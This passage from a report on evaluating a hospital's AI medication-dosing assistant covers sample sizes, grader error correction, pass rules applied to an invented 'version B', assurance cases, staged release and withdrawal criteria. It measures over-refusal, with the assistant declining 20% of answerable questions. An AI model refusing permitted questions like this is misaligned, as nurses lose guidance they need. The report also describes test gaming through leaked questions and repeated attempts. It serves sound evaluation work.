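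The random sample has to be larger. To show an error rate of at most 2%, the pharmacists could grade 1,300 answers and allow up to 17 errors. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% would pass about nine times in ten. Getting 1,300 answers at 70% coverage takes nearly 1,860 questions, or about 2,850 with the challenge sets. If two pharmacists each spend two minutes on every question, grading takes 190 hours in total.

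### Graders make mistakes too

Two pharmacists grade each reply separately, and a third settles disagreements. None of them should know which version or vendor produced the reply. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* describes a test in which three experts graded answers from six systems to 50 questions about mouth cancer, each asked three times. The researchers planned in advance to check whether the blinding worked. The hospital could do this by asking graders to guess which version produced each reply. If they guess well, the layout or wording is revealing the version.

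Cheaper graders make errors of their own. In the tests for *ARCagent*, keyword-matching software scored every model too low, by 10.1 percentage points on average, because clinical facts can be worded in many ways. An AI grader handles rewording better, but a high rate of agreement with doctors may not show that it grades well. Ren compared AI graders with physicians who had judged whether answers met particular criteria. A grader that marked every criterion "met" would have agreed with the physicians' consensus 85.2% of the time, more often than the grader Ren chose, which agreed 81.6% of the time. Yet the chosen grader recognised 67.9% of the failures, all of which the other would have missed.

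Two rates therefore matter. Let s be the share of wrong answers that the grader marks wrong, and a the share of right answers that it marks wrong by mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Applied to errors, it is

$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{\text{share marked wrong} - a}{s - a}$$

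Suppose an AI grader has s = 90% and a = 5%. On version B's 700 answers, it would mark about 47 wrong, or 6.7%. The correction gives (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 = 2%, which is the correct error rate. But if a is really 4%, the same 6.7% implies a true error rate of 3.1%, so a small error in estimating a can change the verdict on the assistant.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into the pass mark. A 2% limit on true errors becomes a 6.7% limit on answers marked wrong. The method then subtracts a margin that depends on how many hand-graded answers were used to estimate s and a. With 50 wrong and 200 right answers graded by hand, and 10,000 graded by the AI, the limit falls to about 4.2%. A perfect assistant would probably fail, because the grader would still mark 5% of its answers as wrong.

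With the AI grader, the pharmacists would have to hand-grade about 2,300 correct answers to give an assistant with a true error rate of 1% a 50% chance of passing. If they dropped the AI grader and checked 1,300 answers themselves, the same assistant would have a 90% chance. Feng and colleagues prove that their method beats hand grading only when the AI grader is good enough. One of their illustrations uses a failure limit of 25%, and a few false alarms matter much less at that limit.

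An AI grader with many false alarms can still help the vendor find errors to fix. But the hospital needs people to make the final judgment on rare errors, and it needs to adjust the error count for their mistakes too. The pharmacists can mix known wrong answers into the set being graded and count how many the graders catch. If the graders catch 90% and never mark a right answer wrong, the 14 errors observed in version B imply a total of about 15.6, an error rate of 2.2%.

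A good refusal explains what is missing, so refusals need graders too. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that an AI grader's judgments of such explanations matched people's on 86 of 100 examples.

### The pass rule, applied to version B

Before the test, the pharmacists give the committee the limits, the sampling method and a rule for interpreting the results. A requirement passes if the whole range of rates consistent with the result is within the limit, and fails if the whole range is outside it. If the limit falls inside the range, the requirement is undecided. The hospital releases the assistant only if every requirement passes.

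The limits on errors and refusals have to apply together, because reducing one can increase the other. Ren's assistant told users to see a doctor in about a third of its replies. A rewritten prompt cut this to about 3% and roughly doubled the correct guidance, with almost no increase in unsafe answers. But in a separate test of 2,989 answers, faulty refusals fell from 27 to 7 while answers with unsupported additions rose from 28 to 55.

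The next table gives version B's results. All the counts are invented. Those for errors and lighter adults are the same as before, and the rest are new. The pharmacists judged 900 of the 1,000 questions answerable. The ranges are 95% limits in each direction.

| Requirement | Result | Range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe errors | 0 of 700 answers | Up to 0.43% | Undecided |
| Wrong answers | 14 of 700 (2.0%) | 1.2% to 3.1% | Undecided |
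| Unsupported claims | 39 of 700 answers (5.6%) | 4.2% to 7.2% | Fails |
| Coverage | 690 of 900 (77%) | 74% to 79% | Passes |
| Over-refusal | 180 of 900 (20%) | 18% to 22% | Fails |
| Hand-off by day | 144 of 150 in time (96%) | 92% to 98% | Passes |
| Hand-off by night | 66 of 150 in time (44%) | 37% to 51% | Fails |
| Repeatability | 188 of 200 (94%) | 90.4% to 96.5% | Passes |
| Adults under 50 kg | 10 of 50 answers wrong (20%) | 11% to 32% | Fails |
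| Records | 300 of 300 complete | At least 99.0% | Passes |

Version B is not ready, and changing its threshold won't fix that. A stricter threshold that releases 600 answers, 6 of them wrong, would meet the error limit, but it would cover at most 67% of answerable questions, which is below the minimum. A looser threshold that releases 800 answers would reduce over-refusal, but 30 of those answers would be wrong, which exceeds the error limit.

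Ten of the 14 errors concern adults under 50 kg. If the assistant handed off every question about them, 4 of its remaining 650 answers would be wrong, well within the limit. But coverage would drop to about 71%, too close to 70% to tell whether it meets the requirement, and over-refusal would get worse. It would be better to fix the search so that it finds the rule for lighter adults. The pharmacists then have to test the repaired version on new questions, because they chose the repair after studying the old ones. Changes to the software won't fix the problem of the pharmacist not answering the phone at night.

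If an assistant must pass every check, one that breaks any limit has at most a 5% chance of release, however many other requirements the hospital adds. But the rule also makes good assistants more likely to be rejected. An assistant with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent checks would pass them all only 35% of the time. The remedy is to use larger samples, with their size agreed before testing starts.

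### From test results to an assurance case

A verdict of "passes" is unreliable if the graders were careless or the vendor tested a different version. An assurance case addresses such problems by explaining why the evidence justifies the conclusion. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts safety cases with compliance-based approaches, which assume that a product is safe if its makers followed particular technical standards.

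*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a stricter way to build an assurance case. The developer starts with a *claim*, a statement about the system that can be true or false, and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on *evidence*, such as a test report. The *argument* explains why the smaller claims lead to the larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. This usually requires a *side claim*, for example that the list of smaller claims is complete. Finally, the developers look for *defeaters*, doubts that could overturn the argument, and record how they dealt with each one.

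This is one full branch, for version B at its stricter threshold. The top claim is that when ward staff ask the assistant about adults, at most 2% of its answers are wrong.

| Part | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | Graders found 6 errors in 600 answers | Signed grading sheets |
| Claim 2 | The questions were a random sample of what ward staff ask | The ward log and the sampling program |
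| Claim 3 | The graders recognise wrong answers | They caught 57 of 60 planted errors |
| Claim 4 | The wards will use the system that was tested | Matching digital fingerprints of the model, documents and settings |
| Side claim | Nothing else could make the test misleading | A review by pharmacists from another hospital |

If all five parts of the argument hold, 6 errors in 600 answers put the upper confidence bound on the error rate at 1.96%, just under the 2% limit.

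A reviewer now questions claim 3 because the graders missed 3 of 60 planted errors and so may have missed a real one. That would make 7 errors in 600 answers and put the upper limit at about 2.2%, so the top claim would no longer follow. This objection is an *undercutting* defeater, because it gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim without showing that the claim is false. In response, the pharmacists plan a new test of 1,200 answers. If the graders find 12 errors, the upper limit will be 1.6%, and it would stay below 2% even if they had missed three more.

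The reviewer also asks where the planted errors came from. If they came from last year's guideline, the graders' success reveals little about doses that have changed since. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss almost the same case, in which engineers had validated their method of judging test results on an earlier version of the system. They judge evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite, using a measure such as

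$$\frac{p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}}}{p_{\text{true}} + p_{\text{false}}}$$

Here p<sub>true</sub> is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and p<sub>false</sub> is the probability if the claim is false. Suppose a week without complaints has a probability of 0.9 if the assistant is good and 0.8 if it is bad. The measure is then 0.06, so the week provides almost no evidence. The probability of six or fewer errors in 600 answers is about 0.6 if the true error rate is 1% and 0.001 if it is 3%, which gives a measure above 0.99.

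A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a trial ward reporting wrong doses far more often than the test predicts. Other doubts can never be removed. No test can rule out, for example, that next winter's patients will differ from this year's. Bloomfield and Rushby allow such residual doubts if someone has examined and consciously accepted them. The hospital would record this one, along with the monitoring meant to detect such a change.

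The 95% in each requirement covers only bad luck in sampling, not the chance that part of the argument is mistaken. If the hospital is 95% sure of each of the argument's five parts, and the parts are independent, it can be only 77% sure that all five hold. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found that even a seven-part fragment of a case about cyberattacks needed 99.3% confidence in every part to reach 95% overall. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures where the parts depend on predictions. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats probability as only one of four perspectives on confidence, alongside sound logic, active challenge and residual risks. These percentages are most useful for finding the weakest part of the argument.

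### How the method can go wrong

People who build a case for a system tend to notice the evidence in its favour. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Recording doubts helps only if someone wants to find them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a second team write a *countercase*, which argues that the top claim is false and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to do this work, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. The challengers could start from *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which sorts doubts from published safety arguments into seven broad categories.

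Test questions can leak into a model's training data, and the model then reproduces answers it could not have worked out. Questions from the hospital's own wards are safer than a public benchmark, but if the assistant runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor receives each question as soon as it is asked. The contract should forbid the vendor from training on these questions. The pharmacists should also write some questions after the vendor has frozen the product, and send them through ordinary ward accounts so that they look like everyday use. Much higher scores on the old questions than on the new ones would suggest a leak.

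Developers can also tune a product to a test without seeing the questions, by trying again. An assistant whose error rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing once, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if nobody counts the failures. The case should therefore list every attempt, and the hospital should divide the 5% by the number of attempts it allows.

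A vendor that chooses the graders can affect the result without being dishonest. Suppose it chooses experts who are used to the product and who overlook 30% of its wrong answers. An assistant with 20 errors in 700 answers would then appear to have 14, the same as version B. The hospital should choose the graders, add known wrong answers to the set they grade, and publish the share they catch alongside the result.

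A safety case can also become what Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They criticise safety cases for the most advanced AI models for concentrating too much on release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and not only because it passed its tests. For the hospital, this means starting the case when it chooses the documents and the threshold, while the design is still easy to change if doubts arise.

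### Do assurance cases find faults?

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, reviewed the research and found poor evidence for the value of safety cases, though all three work in the field. The main study of effectiveness relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners. Accounts of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. A direct comparison would mean assuring the same system twice by different methods, which few managers would pay for. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) adds that any effect is hard to measure because the accidents safety cases are meant to prevent are so rare, and that practice varies widely between industries.

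Habli and colleagues say that weak evidence that safety cases work is not evidence that they fail. They raise the possibility that safety cases work by making engineers understand their systems better. If so, a hospital that asked an AI model to write its safety case would get the document without the better understanding.

In England's health service, two standards require manufacturers and health organisations to produce clinical safety cases for digital products. NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that a hospital has the right to see the manufacturer's safety case report and must assess the risks of its own deployment. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Among deployments with assurance data, 70.1% had no documented assurance and 17.3%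 fully met both standards. The study did not measure injuries, so it cannot show whether the assured products were safer.

In focus groups for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, everyone wanted to keep the standards mandatory. But participants found gaps in their coverage of AI, wanted stronger monitoring after release and thought enforcement was inadequate. The consultation closed in September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

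The case for using the method at the hospital is therefore modest. The method takes little time compared with 190 hours of grading, and it requires someone to write down why the grading should be believed. The numerical tests matter more, and the hospital should not cut them to make time for a longer document.

### Release in stages, and withdrawal

Even a version that passes every test has only answered questions under supervision. Ren planned a field test of the Zanzibar assistant, but it could not go ahead, so nobody knows how well the assistant works in real care. The hospital can gather evidence of how its own version performs in real care in stages.

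| Stage | Who sees the answers | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Graders only | 2,995 answers in a row without a severe error, and every other requirement passes |
| One ward, daytime | Nurses; a pharmacist reviews every answer within the hour | Nurses choose the right dose more often than with the guideline alone |
| All wards, daytime | Nurses; pharmacists grade a weekly sample | Three months without breaking a limit |
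| Nights | Nurses, once a night pharmacist is available | Hand-offs meet the 15-minute limit |

The shadow stage settles the requirement on severe errors, which version B's 700 answers left undecided. At 700 answers a week, this stage takes a little over four weeks if no severe error occurs. Checking the answers for severe errors takes about 50 hours, at one minute per answer. The assistant should also stay within what the hospital has tested. Ren withdrew a bilingual version because nobody had evaluated the safety instructions in Swahili.

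After release, the weekly sample and the refusal rate can reveal drift, but the hospital has to decide beforehand when it would stop using the assistant. After one confirmed severe error, the pharmacists block that type of question within the hour. If two occur within 3,000 answers, the hospital withdraws the assistant completely. If staff detect every severe error, this rule would lead to withdrawal about 80% of the time for an assistant that makes severe errors at the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000, and only about 4% of the time for one with a tenth of that rate. The hospital also reverts to the previous version if the vendor changes the model without notice, and suspends the assistant if it stops keeping complete records.

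The chief pharmacist should be able to suspend the assistant at any hour without anyone else's approval, but only the safety committee should be able to restart it. If suspending it required a meeting, wrong doses could reach the wards while the person on duty waited.

Withdrawing the assistant has the same effect as having it refuse every question. At five minutes a call, 1,000 questions a week would take the pharmacists 83 hours, compared with 25 hours for the questions version B refuses. A hospital that has cut pharmacist posts can't safely withdraw the assistant, even if its rules require it. Hospitals should keep enough staff on call to cover a withdrawal, and have each ward work one shift a month without the assistant, using the guideline and the phone.
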